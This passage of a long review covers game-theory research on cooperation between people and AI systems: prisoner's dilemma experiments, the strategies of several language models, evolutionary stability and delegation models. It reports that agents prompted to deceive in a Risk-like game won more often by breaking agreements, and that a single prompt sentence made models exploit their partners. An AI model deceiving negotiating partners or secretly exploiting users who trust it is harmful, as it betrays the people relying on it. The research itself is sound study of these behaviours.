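| Always cooperate | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073 | 0.656 |
| Grim trigger | 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.008 | 0.656 |
| Always defect | 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If nobody defects, the method can rule out constant defection but can't distinguish between the other three strategies. Only rounds that follow a defection help with that. If a player cooperates after the partner defects once, constant cooperation becomes nine times as likely an explanation as tit-for-tat. The method is therefore weakest in the groups that cooperate most. Rounds that follow a defection made up 47% of rounds without a chat, 29% with a human partner, and 16% in both groups that chatted with GPT-5.2.

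These are the estimated shares. A two-round punisher answers a defection with two rounds of defection and then cooperates again.

| Participants' strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
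| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

The near-disappearance of constant defection is the firmest result, since a constant defector looks different from a cooperator in every round. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with AI. The fall in tit-for-tat from 40% to zero is statistically clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation from 15% to 40% is less certain (p = 0.062). More than half of the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round still appear to have followed some conditional rule. An earlier version of the paper described cooperation with the AI as based on conditional rules and lacking the trust that people have in each other.

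The two groups in this comparison also differed in location and chat time. Those who played GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster and had 120 seconds for each chat, to allow for the model's delays, while those who played each other were in Birmingham and had 40 seconds. The student populations are similar, but a longer chat may itself change how people play.

### Whether unconditional cooperation can last

If the participants who seemed to cooperate unconditionally really did so, their side of the relationship was stable, because no strategy earns more than constant cooperation against a partner that plays tit-for-tat. But GPT-5.2 earned an expected 150 points per game from an unconditional cooperator and could have earned 185 by always defecting, so the pair was not in Nash equilibrium. Cooperation lasted because the model did not switch to defecting.

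A partner can't usually tell in advance who will retaliate, so it's more realistic to ask what defection would earn against the whole group. Taking the estimated shares at face value and ignoring slips gives the following expected totals per game:

| Group that the partner faces | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Played GPT-5.2 without a chat | 103 | 117 |
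| Chatted with GPT-5.2 once per game | 121 | 148 |
| Chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round | 148 | 145 |
| Chatted with a person before every round | 119 | 146 |

In three of the groups, enough people retaliated that always defecting would have done clearly worse than playing tit-for-tat. Against the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, the two strategies would have done about equally well. That group cooperated the most and would have been the easiest to exploit.

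This conclusion assumes that the 40% whom the method counts as unconditional cooperators would keep cooperating after a defection, which the data can't establish. If they were tit-for-tat players who never met a defection, constant defection would earn only 116 against this group. Having the AI defect on purpose in a few games would help settle this. People might also stop cooperating after one bad game, in which case the exploitation would not last long.

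### When people exploit the machine

People can also exploit AI partners. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments comparing how people treated human and AI partners. People trusted the AI partners but cooperated less with them than with human ones. Researchers call this lower cooperation the machine penalty.

People may defect in self-defence because they expect their partner to defect, or to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, and a low cooperation rate doesn't show which. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, separated the two motives by recording what participants expected as well as what they chose. Their artificial agent played on behalf of a human, so defecting against it cost that person money.

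In single rounds, people cooperated as often with the agent as with other people. In repeated games of fixed length they cooperated less with it, and they were more likely to exploit it when they expected it to cooperate. Such exploitation could explain why, in the games without a chat in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people opened with cooperation only 50 to 65% of the time against a model that almost always did. But Anwar and Georgalos did not ask people what they expected, so some may have defected because they feared the model would.

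The two experiments used different AI agents and different games, so their findings on the machine penalty don't contradict each other. Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty once people could chat, but they had no group in which people played each other without chat. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues used games with a known end, which tempts people to exploit a partner that is still cooperating near the end.

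Even without a chat, the penalty doesn't appear in every experiment. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* also recorded expectations in a prisoner's dilemma and found much the same pattern whether the partner was labelled "AI" or "human". Nearly half of the participants expected cooperation and cooperated, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. Exploitation was relatively rare under both labels.

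The way an opponent is described can change how people play, even if nothing else changes. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three sets of 50 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers described the opponent as a person in one set, a rule-based program in another and a language model in the third, but OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo played all three. The description significantly affected how often people cooperated, how long they took to decide and how readily they restored trust.

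This design holds the model constant but not its behaviour. GPT-4 Turbo saw each of the participant's moves, so if a participant opened slightly more suspiciously, the model could have defected in response, which would have seemed to justify the suspicion. Over 50 rounds, a small initial effect of the label could grow into a large difference in cooperation. The sample was also small, and each person's experience in one set could have influenced how they played the next.

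What an AI partner says and whether it keeps its word seem to affect people's cooperation at least as much as whether it is labeled an AI. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80% of people committed to cooperate and did so when the partner proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was an AI or a person. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested language-model agents with selfish, cooperative and fair personas on 1,152 people, in games with communication. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did, even though they occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, as the human participants did.

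The failure of the cooperative persona fits the theory of repeated games, in which a partner that cooperates no matter what gives a selfish person no reason to cooperate in return. The failure also suggests that developers who want people to cooperate with an AI agent shouldn't simply make it as agreeable as possible.

### The strategies of language models

Experiments with people show only how a model responds to the situations that people happen to create. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models from 2024 and 2025 for a first move and for a move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, asking each question 50 times. The game had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they described it in neutral terms, calling the actions L and R.

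All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and all but Gemini always cooperated in the first round. They differed in how they handled defection:

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting the other | Cooperates after mutual defection | Closest named strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Always | Always | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 1 time in 50 | 21 times in 50 | Win-stay-lose-shift |
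| GPT-4o | Never | Never | Never | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | Never | 27 times in 50 | Usually | Between Forgiver and win-stay-lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 times in 50 | 49 times in 50 | 28 times in 50 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies are partner strategies in an endless game. Their definition is looser than the one Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund use, because it requires a partner strategy to stop an opponent from earning more than mutual cooperation would bring but doesn't require it to protect its user. A Forgiver retaliates once and then offers cooperation again, so it does as badly against a constant defector as win-stay-lose-shift does, averaging 0.5 points per round to the defector's 3.

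Even this weaker protection fails in a game that ends. If the expected length is 100 rounds, a constant defector earns about 301 points against a Forgiver, compared with 300 for a cooperator. The gain from defecting is tiny, but it grows as games get shorter. When the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round (δ = 0.5), the defector expects 7.3 points instead of 6. Claude Sonnet 4 kept choosing Forgiver even when the prompt gave those odds.

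The other models adjusted unevenly. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the game got shorter, as theory predicts, but their strategies weren't Nash equilibria at any of the stated lengths. Llama switched to grim trigger whenever the prompt mentioned a chance of the game ending, however large that chance was. Because grim trigger is an equilibrium at every length tested, Llama came closer to the theory than Gemini and GPT-5 did, even though it didn't adjust to the length. According to Anwar and Georgalos, an earlier version of *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of GPT-3.5 agents were similarly insensitive to the chance of continuing.

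When the five models played each other in games with a known length of ten rounds, four of them cooperated throughout. GPT-5 defected only in the last round, taking the gain available there without reasoning backward to the earlier rounds.

One extra sentence in the prompt changed the strategies far more than the length of the game did:

| Sentence added | What the models did |
| --- | --- |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | All five switched to constant defection, with some hesitation in the first round from two |
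| "Maximize your own number of points" | Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost always; GPT-5 and Llama stayed conditional |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | All five moved close to Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Four of the five cooperated unconditionally |

The second sentence sounds harmless, and it resembles both what a business might tell an agent that negotiates for it and what Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo. Some models took it as a reason to defect, which is a poor strategy in a long game because defecting against a conditional cooperator soon earns only 1 point per round. This sensitivity to wording is also a risk for people who cooperate with an AI system because it has always cooperated before, since the company running the system could make it exploit them with a sentence they never see.

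The method has a weakness similar to the one in the human experiments. Pal and colleagues asked about each situation separately and allowed no explanation, whereas a model in a real game can see the whole history and may reason at length. Describing a strategy by its response to the last round alone also misses the effect of earlier rounds. When the prompt described the last two rounds, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that.

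### Alliances that shift during a game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has one partner and two actions, so they can change the relationship only by treating that partner differently. In a game with several players, they can also leave one ally for another. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cooperate to Compete*, using a conquest game modelled on the board game Risk. Four players hold territory on a map with four regions, and each has a secret goal of controlling two of them. Players can negotiate in private, send troops to help each other, and attack. No rule enforces their agreements, and only one player can win.

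Forty students and faculty members from one university played 82 games, each against three AI agents. O'Neill and colleagues then had AI agents play from the same starting positions. They compared the human players with the average of six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players.

| | People | Average of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
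| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops to an opponent, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Opponents negotiated with | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
| Separation between negotiating partners and targets of attack | 0.845 | 0.930 | 0.838 |

The last row measures how much players separated the opponents they talked to from those they attacked. People scored lower than the average model, so they were more willing to attack someone they had negotiated with, or to negotiate with someone they had attacked. Gemini 3.1 Pro was as willing to do this as people were. The difference therefore doesn't hold for every model, and it may shrink as models improve, although one strong model isn't enough to establish a trend.

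People also bargained harder, reaching a deal in a smaller share of negotiations than the models did. The paper gives the human rate as 73.5% in its introduction but 83.5% in its results. People almost never promised to send troops to an opponent. The paper's summary describes them as significantly less reliable than the AI agents, but their rate of keeping agreements was significantly different only from Gemini's, not from the models' average.

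Being free to negotiate with any opponent seems to have helped agents win. In a larger set of 162 starting positions, the average model won 22.2% of games. When O'Neill and colleagues barred an agent from negotiating, it won 12.3%. When they told it to deal with only one opponent, it won 16.7%, though that drop could be due to chance. It also kept more of its agreements, 77% instead of 71%.

When an agent was prompted to deceive, its win rate rose to 32.7% and it kept fewer of its agreements. In a game that one player must win, betrayal near the end carries little risk because the victim has no later round in which to retaliate. The victims here were other AI agents, which may be easier to deceive than people.

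O'Neill and colleagues did not run games with only human players, so their study does not show whether participants switched sides so readily because their opponents were machines or would do so against anyone.

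## How a change of strategy turns one relationship into another

The players in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game changed sides on purpose. A relationship can also change type without anyone intending it, through a slip, a software update or the gradual spread of a new strategy. It can also change when one side starts adapting faster than the other, as in the cursor experiments. The payoffs don't have to change in any of these cases, and in the prisoner's dilemma they stay at 5, 3, 1 and 0.

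### Mistakes that start and end feuds

One accidental defection is enough to start a feud between two tit-for-tat players. In each round of the feud, one player is due to retaliate and the other to cooperate. If the retaliator slips and cooperates, the feud ends and cooperation resumes. If the other player slips and defects, both go on defecting until someone cooperates by mistake, which restarts the feud. When each player slips with a small probability e, these are the chances of moving from one pattern to another in any round:

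| From | To | Chance per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual cooperation | Feud | 2e |
| Feud | Mutual cooperation | e |
| Feud | Mutual defection | e |
| Mutual defection | Feud | 2e |

In the long run, moves in opposite directions balance, so the pair spends half its time feuding, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection. This gives the long-run average of 2.25 per round (2.5/2 + 3/4 + 1/4). The error rate cancels out, so rarer mistakes only postpone the damage. Molander (1985) likewise found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

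The delay can still matter a lot. If each player slips in 1% of rounds, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then average a payoff of 2.95 per round in games expected to last 5 rounds, 2.53 in games expected to last 100, and 2.29 in games expected to last 1,000. A slip will probably happen during a collaboration that runs for months, but probably not during a short exchange with a chatbot.

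Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. If both players forgive each defection with probability g, a feud ends as soon as the player whose turn it is to retaliate forgives instead. With g = 1/3, a feud ends after two retaliations on average, and the long-run payoff at a 1% error rate rises from 2.25 to 2.97.

A partner who forgives too often can be exploited. A player who defects once against a forgiving partner gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if there is one (probability δ) and the partner retaliates (probability 1 − g). The player has no average gain from defecting if 3δ(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1 − 2/(3δ). This limit is about 1/3 in a very long game but only 1/6 at δ = 0.8.

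Another remedy is contrition, where a player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares contrition with generosity in tournaments and simulations. Generosity works very well against players who haven't adapted to noise, while contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a strategy that temporarily switches to the opposite of tit-for-tat to recover from a mistake. Contrition works only if the offender knows about the offence. An agent whose message never arrived may look like a defector without knowing it, and then the other side has to be generous.

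People respond to noise much as the theory suggests. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that accidental bad outcomes reduced people's cooperation with a strict tit-for-tat partner, and that generosity helped overcome the problem.

### When a new version takes over

A slip lasts one round, but a new version of an AI system can change every later move. Suppose the translator plays tit-for-tat and has been cooperating with the old version of the agent, and the developer then installs a new version that remembers nothing:

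| New version's strategy | What happens next | Resulting relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Both keep cooperating | Partnership |
| Always cooperate | Both keep cooperating | Apparent partnership in which the translator could exploit the agent |
| Defect first, then copy | They take turns defecting and average 2.5 each | Feud |
| Always defect | The translator gets 0 once, then both get 1 | Mutual conflict |

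An update can also end a feud. If the new version opens with cooperation in a round when the translator is due to cooperate, the partnership resumes. This happens half the time if the update comes in a random round.

To the translator, a new strategy at first looks like a mistake. Suppose the agent's old version defected by accident once in 100 rounds, and the translator thinks that in any round there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a constant defector has replaced it. By Bayes' rule, a single defection raises the probability of a replacement to only 9%. If the translator cooperates anyway and the agent defects again, the probability rises to 91%. Forgiving once therefore tests for a replacement and risks little. Announcing the update would make even the first defection informative.

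There seems to be no experiment in which a developer's new model replaced one that people had grown used to, so the evidence is indirect. Affonso found large differences in cooperation between successive models, and Singh and colleagues' ten-person experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly people adjust to a change in strategy. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) predicts, from theory alone, that a user who comes to see a model as unreliable will change strategy abruptly and settle into a new routine. None of these sources establishes how long users' trust in an old version carries over to a new one, and therefore how much a worse version could take from them before they reacted.

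### Stability against newcomers

When many people and AI systems meet in pairs, a strategy can also spread because others copy it or because its users prosper. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that a rare newcomer can't displace. Write E(S, M) for the payoff of strategy S against strategy M. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of these holds:

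- E(S, S) > E(M, S)
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

For a strategy to be evolutionarily stable, any newcomer must do worse against it than it does against itself, or do equally well but then do worse against other newcomers than the established strategy does. Nash equilibrium requires only that E(S, S) be at least as large as E(M, S), so a newcomer that ties in every encounter rules out evolutionary stability but not Nash equilibrium. "Always cooperate" ties in this way with tit-for-tat, since every pairing of the two strategies earns the same.

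No pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When a pure strategy meets a copy of itself, play follows a single path, and most of the strategy's instructions cover situations that never arise. A newcomer that differs only in those instructions behaves identically in every encounter, so it earns the same payoff.

Such ties can matter, and Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that their result casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about how reciprocity evolves. Suppose two new strategies enter a tit-for-tat population together. A few players retaliate only after two defections in a row, and a few others defect first and then copy. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player who meets someone who defects first alternates defections with them and earns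 23.7. The more patient player ignores the first defection and earns 27. Both earn 30 against everyone else, so the patient strategy spreads.

Mistakes change this result because they make every sequence of moves possible. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every such sequence. Tit-for-tat fails this test because retaliating after a mistake earns less than forgiving it. "Always defect" passes, and so does a contrite version of tit-for-tat, which makes amends for its own mistakes, if δ is above 2/3. Small errors can therefore help keep cooperation stable between contrite players, even though they ruin it between tit-for-tat players.

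### Tipping points and hidden drift

Suppose first that everyone in a population plays either grim trigger or "always defect", and that the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads. If a share x plays grim trigger, its average payoff per round is 3x + δ(1 − x), and a defector's is (5 − 4δ)x + (1 − x). Grim trigger earns more if

x > (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1)

The share of grim players has a tipping point. Above it, the population moves to full cooperation, and below it, to full defection. The tipping point is about 6% at δ = 0.9 and 50% at δ = 0.6.

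A single AI update could cross that threshold. Suppose copies of one model make up a tenth of a population of defectors, with δ = 0.9. If an update switches those copies from "always defect" to grim trigger, cooperation becomes the better strategy for everyone else. Cooperation in a population of grim trigger players is also hard to undo, because defectors would have to make up more than 94% of the population.

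That protection fades if unconditional cooperators drift in unnoticed, as they can among tit-for-tat players. At δ = 0.9, a defector earns 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a grim player, while the others earn 30 from each other. If c is the share of unconditional cooperators, the defector does better when 50c + 14(1 − c) > 30, or c > 4/9. These are the two thresholds at other values of δ:

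| δ | Grim players needed for cooperation to spread among defectors | Unconditional cooperators needed for defectors to invade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 49% |

A longer future makes cooperation much easier to start, but it can't protect a population in which more than half cooperate unconditionally.

The outcome of an invasion depends on how far the population has drifted toward unconditional cooperation. In the standard model, the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population average. Suppose 1% of players are defectors at δ = 0.9. If the rest are about half unconditional cooperators and half tit-for-tat players, the defectors peak at around 4% and then die out, because they exploit mainly the unconditional cooperators and so leave relatively more players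 who retaliate. If 90% of the population cooperates unconditionally and 9% plays tit-for-tat, the defectors take over. A steady trickle of defectors can therefore protect a population by keeping enough retaliators in it.

Mistakes give unconditional cooperators an advantage among tit-for-tat players, so the shift toward unconditional cooperation no longer depends on drift. In a very long game, tit-for-tat players average 2.25 per round against each other, while an unconditional cooperator averages almost 3 against them. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* models a population of 100 with a 1% error rate and finds a cycle from "always defect" to tit-for-tat, then to "always cooperate" and back to "always defect". For the values it uses, "always defect" is the most common of the four strategies allowed.

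The return to cooperation can be equally indirect. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, one route starts with players who defect first and then copy. They behave just like the constant defectors around them, so their numbers can grow by chance. Players who cooperate twice before copying can then establish cooperation with them. At δ = 0.9, these cooperators earn 27 from a player who defects first and then copies and 8.1 from a constant defector, while everyone else earns 10, so they spread once the first group exceeds 10%. In the paper's simulations of 512 and 1,024 players with no limit on memory, populations kept cycling between cooperation and defection. The paper argues that cleverer strategies wouldn't stop this, and that how players come to try new strategies matters more. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami,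 2010) also found that mutation and replacement rates affect whether players cooperate or defect, though memory mattered in its model too.

Agreeable AI models could produce the same drift. If developers reward models for pleasing users, and users mostly cooperate, a model that never retaliates will score as well as one that would, because the two behave differently only when someone tries to exploit them.

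### Which convention survives random mistakes

Even when history seems to have decided which of several equilibria a population follows, the population will eventually leave it if players occasionally make random moves. Some equilibria are harder to leave than others. H. Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), and Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), used this to predict which convention a population will follow most of the time. As random moves become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at the "stochastically stable" equilibrium, the one that takes the most simultaneous random moves to leave and the fewest to reach.

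In a population of 100 players who choose between grim trigger and constant defection at δ = 0.9, about six must try grim trigger at once to tip the population from defection into cooperation, and about 94 must defect at once to tip it back. The second is so much rarer that cooperation prevails in the long run. At δ = 0.55, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but 69% of players must play grim trigger to reach the tipping point, so random changes of strategy favour defection. The dividing line is δ = 0.6, where the two basins of attraction are equally large.

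However, reaching the long-run outcome can take a very long time. If each of the 100 defectors tries grim trigger in 1% of rounds, the six or more needed do so together about once in 1,900 rounds. In a population of 1,000, the 59 needed would practically never do so together. Large populations stay where they start unless players interact mainly with a few neighbours or something makes them change together.

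Copies of an AI model change together. The calculation above assumes that mistakes are independent, which makes 94 of them far less likely than six. But one faulty update can cause all the copies to make the same mistake in the same round, and this is as likely as one bad decision by a developer. A large basin therefore offers much less protection than it does in a population of people.

### When people and AI systems form separate populations

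The discussion so far has assumed a single population, in which a newcomer sometimes meets its own kind. That never happens if people interact only with AI systems and AI systems only with people. A new AI strategy that does as well against people as the old one can't lose ground by doing badly against itself, so the second half of Maynard Smith and Price's definition never applies. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that only strict Nash equilibria are evolutionarily stable between two distinct populations. In a strict equilibrium, either side does worse if it alone changes its strategy.

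Two tit-for-tat populations aren't in strict equilibrium, because either could switch to unconditional cooperation without lowering its payoff. If players never make mistakes, no pair of strategies in the full repeated prisoner's dilemma is a strict equilibrium, because some instructions are always for situations that never arise, and changing them doesn't affect payoffs. Both sides of every partnership between people and AI systems can then drift. If we allow only grim trigger and constant defection, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both become strict equilibria for δ above 1/2. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly attributes the stable cooperation it finds partly to its restricted set of strategies.

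Selten's result also rules out equilibria in which players randomise. This matters for Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, who apply three models from evolutionary biology to people and AI: the hawk-dove game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the war of attrition, in which two rivals suffer growing losses until one gives up. In the hawk-dove game, hawks fight for a resource and doves share it or retreat. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof use this game to predict a mixed equilibrium between humans and AI in which neither cooperation nor competition dominates.

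Hawk-dove has the same structure as the game of chicken over a key term, where insisting is the hawk's move and giving way is the dove's. In a single population, play settles with 2/3 of players giving way. If more than 2/3 give way, insisting does better and spreads, which brings the share giving way back down.

Between two populations, the same incentive pushes each toward the opposite strategy from the other. Suppose slightly more than 2/3 of AI agents give way. People then gain by insisting, so more of them insist. This makes giving way better for the agents, so more of them give way, until all people insist and all agents give way. A small shift in the other direction ends with the agents insisting and people giving way. The theory therefore predicts that one side will dominate, but not which one.

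Real people and AI agents also deal with their own kind. If both groups have the same share r of their encounters within their own group and gradually adapt towards the strategy with the higher payoff, the mixed equilibrium is stable when r is above 1/2 and unstable when it is below. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof's prediction could hold if people mostly compete with people and agents with agents, but the human-AI encounters they set out to describe tend to destabilise the mixed equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the war of attrition, for which they do mention asymmetric equilibria, where one side persists and the other gives up at once.

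The SOHAI-Chess simulation can't settle the matter. It pairs a human agent with an agent that represents ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in health policy and regulation. Most of the human agent's default trait values are the share of eight papers that mention the trait. Rationality gets 0.88 because seven papers mention it, while compassion gets 0.25 and adaptation 0.13. But the number of papers that mention compassion doesn't measure how strongly compassion affects a decision. The AI agents' values for learning and autonomy are assumptions based on developers' stated design principles.

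The simulated Claude ends in cooperation in all three games, which doesn't fit the general prediction of mixed outcomes either. The model comes close to assuming this result, since it gives Claude a high disposition to cooperate and penalizes conflict more heavily for more capable systems. The model's vocabulary is useful for listing the ways people and AI systems might compete. Users can rerun the software with other values, but its output isn't evidence about which equilibrium real people and AI systems will reach.

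### Simulated people who hate losing

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates humans using prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain, and overweight small probabilities. The AI player is a Q-learner, which learns by trial and error to maximise its average payoff. A "learning human" also learns by trial and error but chooses by prospect theory, and an "aware human" knows the payoffs from the start. Each pair plays 50,000 rounds of one of seven games, remembering either nothing or the last two rounds.

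In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs ended in mutual defection. Two rounds of memory are enough to play tit-for-tat, but the learners didn't adopt it. Two AI players also ended in mutual defection, so loss aversion isn't needed to explain the result.

In the stag hunt, two players get 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt a hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Without memory, two AI players always settled on hares. When a learning human replaced one of them, the pair settled on stags under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. A change in one player's psychology was enough to move the pair to a better equilibrium. But each player does better hunting a stag if the other does so with probability above 1/2, so the two equilibria have equally large basins of attraction, and small differences in learning can decide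 the outcome.

The aware human resembles a would-be leader more than a typical person. Like the leader in a Stackelberg equilibrium, it chooses by anticipating the other side's best reply. This works against learners. In battle of the sexes, where each side prefers a different way of coordinating, the aware human always got the outcome it preferred. When two aware humans played each other, each insisted on its own preference and both earned nothing for the whole run. In chicken, they crashed in every round and lost 10 each time. They never changed course, because an aware human doesn't respond to what the other side actually does.

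Learning humans never secured their favourite outcome in battle of the sexes. In the version without memory, they often gave way about 90% of the time and insisted the rest of the time, which lost them points because the other side always insisted. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the difference between two options feels small when both are far above the reference point. The AI player had no clear advantage in chicken.

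Several of the unusual points where play settled may come from the program. If a player's two options differ in value by less than 0.1, the program chooses almost at random between them, so a 50–50 mix can reflect this rule and need not be an equilibrium. In repeated battle of the sexes, some results changed when the simulated human and AI players swapped seats, although the two seats are equivalent. In a game designed to defeat players with human-like preferences, two ordinary AI players also failed to reach the equilibrium. The simulations had no human participants and are best read as a warning that where play settles can depend on details of learning that equilibrium theory leaves out.

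### Delegating and checking

For most users, the everyday choice is how far to check an AI system's work. Hila distinguishes five strategies:

| Strategy | What the user does |
| --- | --- |
| Reflective augmentation | Challenges the output and accepts only what they can justify themselves |
| Collaborative synthesis | Sets the goals and refines drafts with the AI over several turns |
| Supervisory verification | Audits the output before using it |
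| Selective offloading | Delegates low-stakes tasks and examines high-stakes ones |
| Instrumental delegation | Accepts the output unless an error stands out |

Users move between these strategies in response to their trust in the system, the errors they notice and the effort of checking. Hila expects three typical paths. People who want to understand their work delegate more as trust grows and less when errors appear. People who want to produce a lot settle on instrumental delegation, because fluent output hides errors. Cautious people start by verifying everything and end up checking selectively. The model doesn't give the probabilities of these moves, so it describes plausible paths without predicting how many people will take each.

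These habits add up to one of three collective outcomes. In "delegation lock-in", careful users give up checking because they can't keep pace with those who don't. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority continues to check. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions require people to disclose and document their use of AI. Hila treats lock-in as a prisoner's dilemma between users, in which delegating pays better whatever others do, but also gives a formula for the value of delegating when a share n of users delegates:

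U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

A strategy is worth P/C + rx, where P is the quality of the results, which falls as more people delegate, C is the effort, r is the benefit of working the same way as others, and x is the share of people using that strategy. Suppose a share n of people delegate and the rest verify. Delegating has quality 10 − 8n and effort 2, verifying has quality 10 and effort 4, and r = 3 for both. Delegating is then worth 5 − n and verifying 5.5 − 3n. If everyone verifies, each person gets 5.5 and nobody gains by delegating. Once more than 25% delegate, everyone else does better to join them, and all end up with 4. A person who went back to verifying alone would get only 2.5.

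With these numbers, lock-in is a coordination problem with a tipping point at 25% delegation. An institution could use punishments or rewards to bring the share of people who delegate below that point and then stop, because people would keep verifying without them. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would have to keep punishing or rewarding people for as long as it wanted them to verify.

If people gain nothing from working alike (r = 0), the same numbers lead to a stable mix in which 62.5% delegate. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) solve a model with mixes of this kind in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. Two people share the benefits of a joint product, and each can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. A person's own work adds b/2 to each partner's payoff and costs the worker c_h. AI work adds a/2 to each and costs its user c_a, which is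 less than c_h. As more people use AI, later models train on more AI output and get worse, so a = b − m × (the share of people using AI), where m is the severity of this "model collapse".

In one example, b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2. If everyone works, each person gets 2.5. The first person to use AI gets 3, so others start using it too, and quality falls. This stops when half the population uses AI. At that point, a has dropped to 3.5, and everyone gets 2.25, less than before AI arrived.

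The general theorem is that if people would do the work without AI, and the population settles on a mix of human and AI work, everyone ends up worse off than they were without AI. In this mix, using AI and working must leave people equally well off. A person who still works gets the same from their own effort as before, but their partner may now contribute less. The mix is stable, and people could easily mistake it for a healthy division of labour.

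The conclusion depends on m. With m = 0.4 in the same example, everyone uses AI and gets 2.6, a small gain. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is hard to quantify, and their model leaves out improvements in AI from other sources. For tasks that nobody would do without AI, they find that AI raises welfare even when collapse is strong.

Habit can lead people to use AI even where it does harm. Baumann and colleagues consider people who divide their time between routine work, where AI helps, and creative work, where it does harm, and who use the same strategy for both. With their example values, 40% of people use AI if all the work is creative, and the average loss is 0.12. As the share of routine work grows, more people adopt AI for everything. When that share reaches 56%, everyone uses AI and the loss is 0.75, even though AI would help if used only for routine work.

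## When AI needs people less: relationships under changing payoffs

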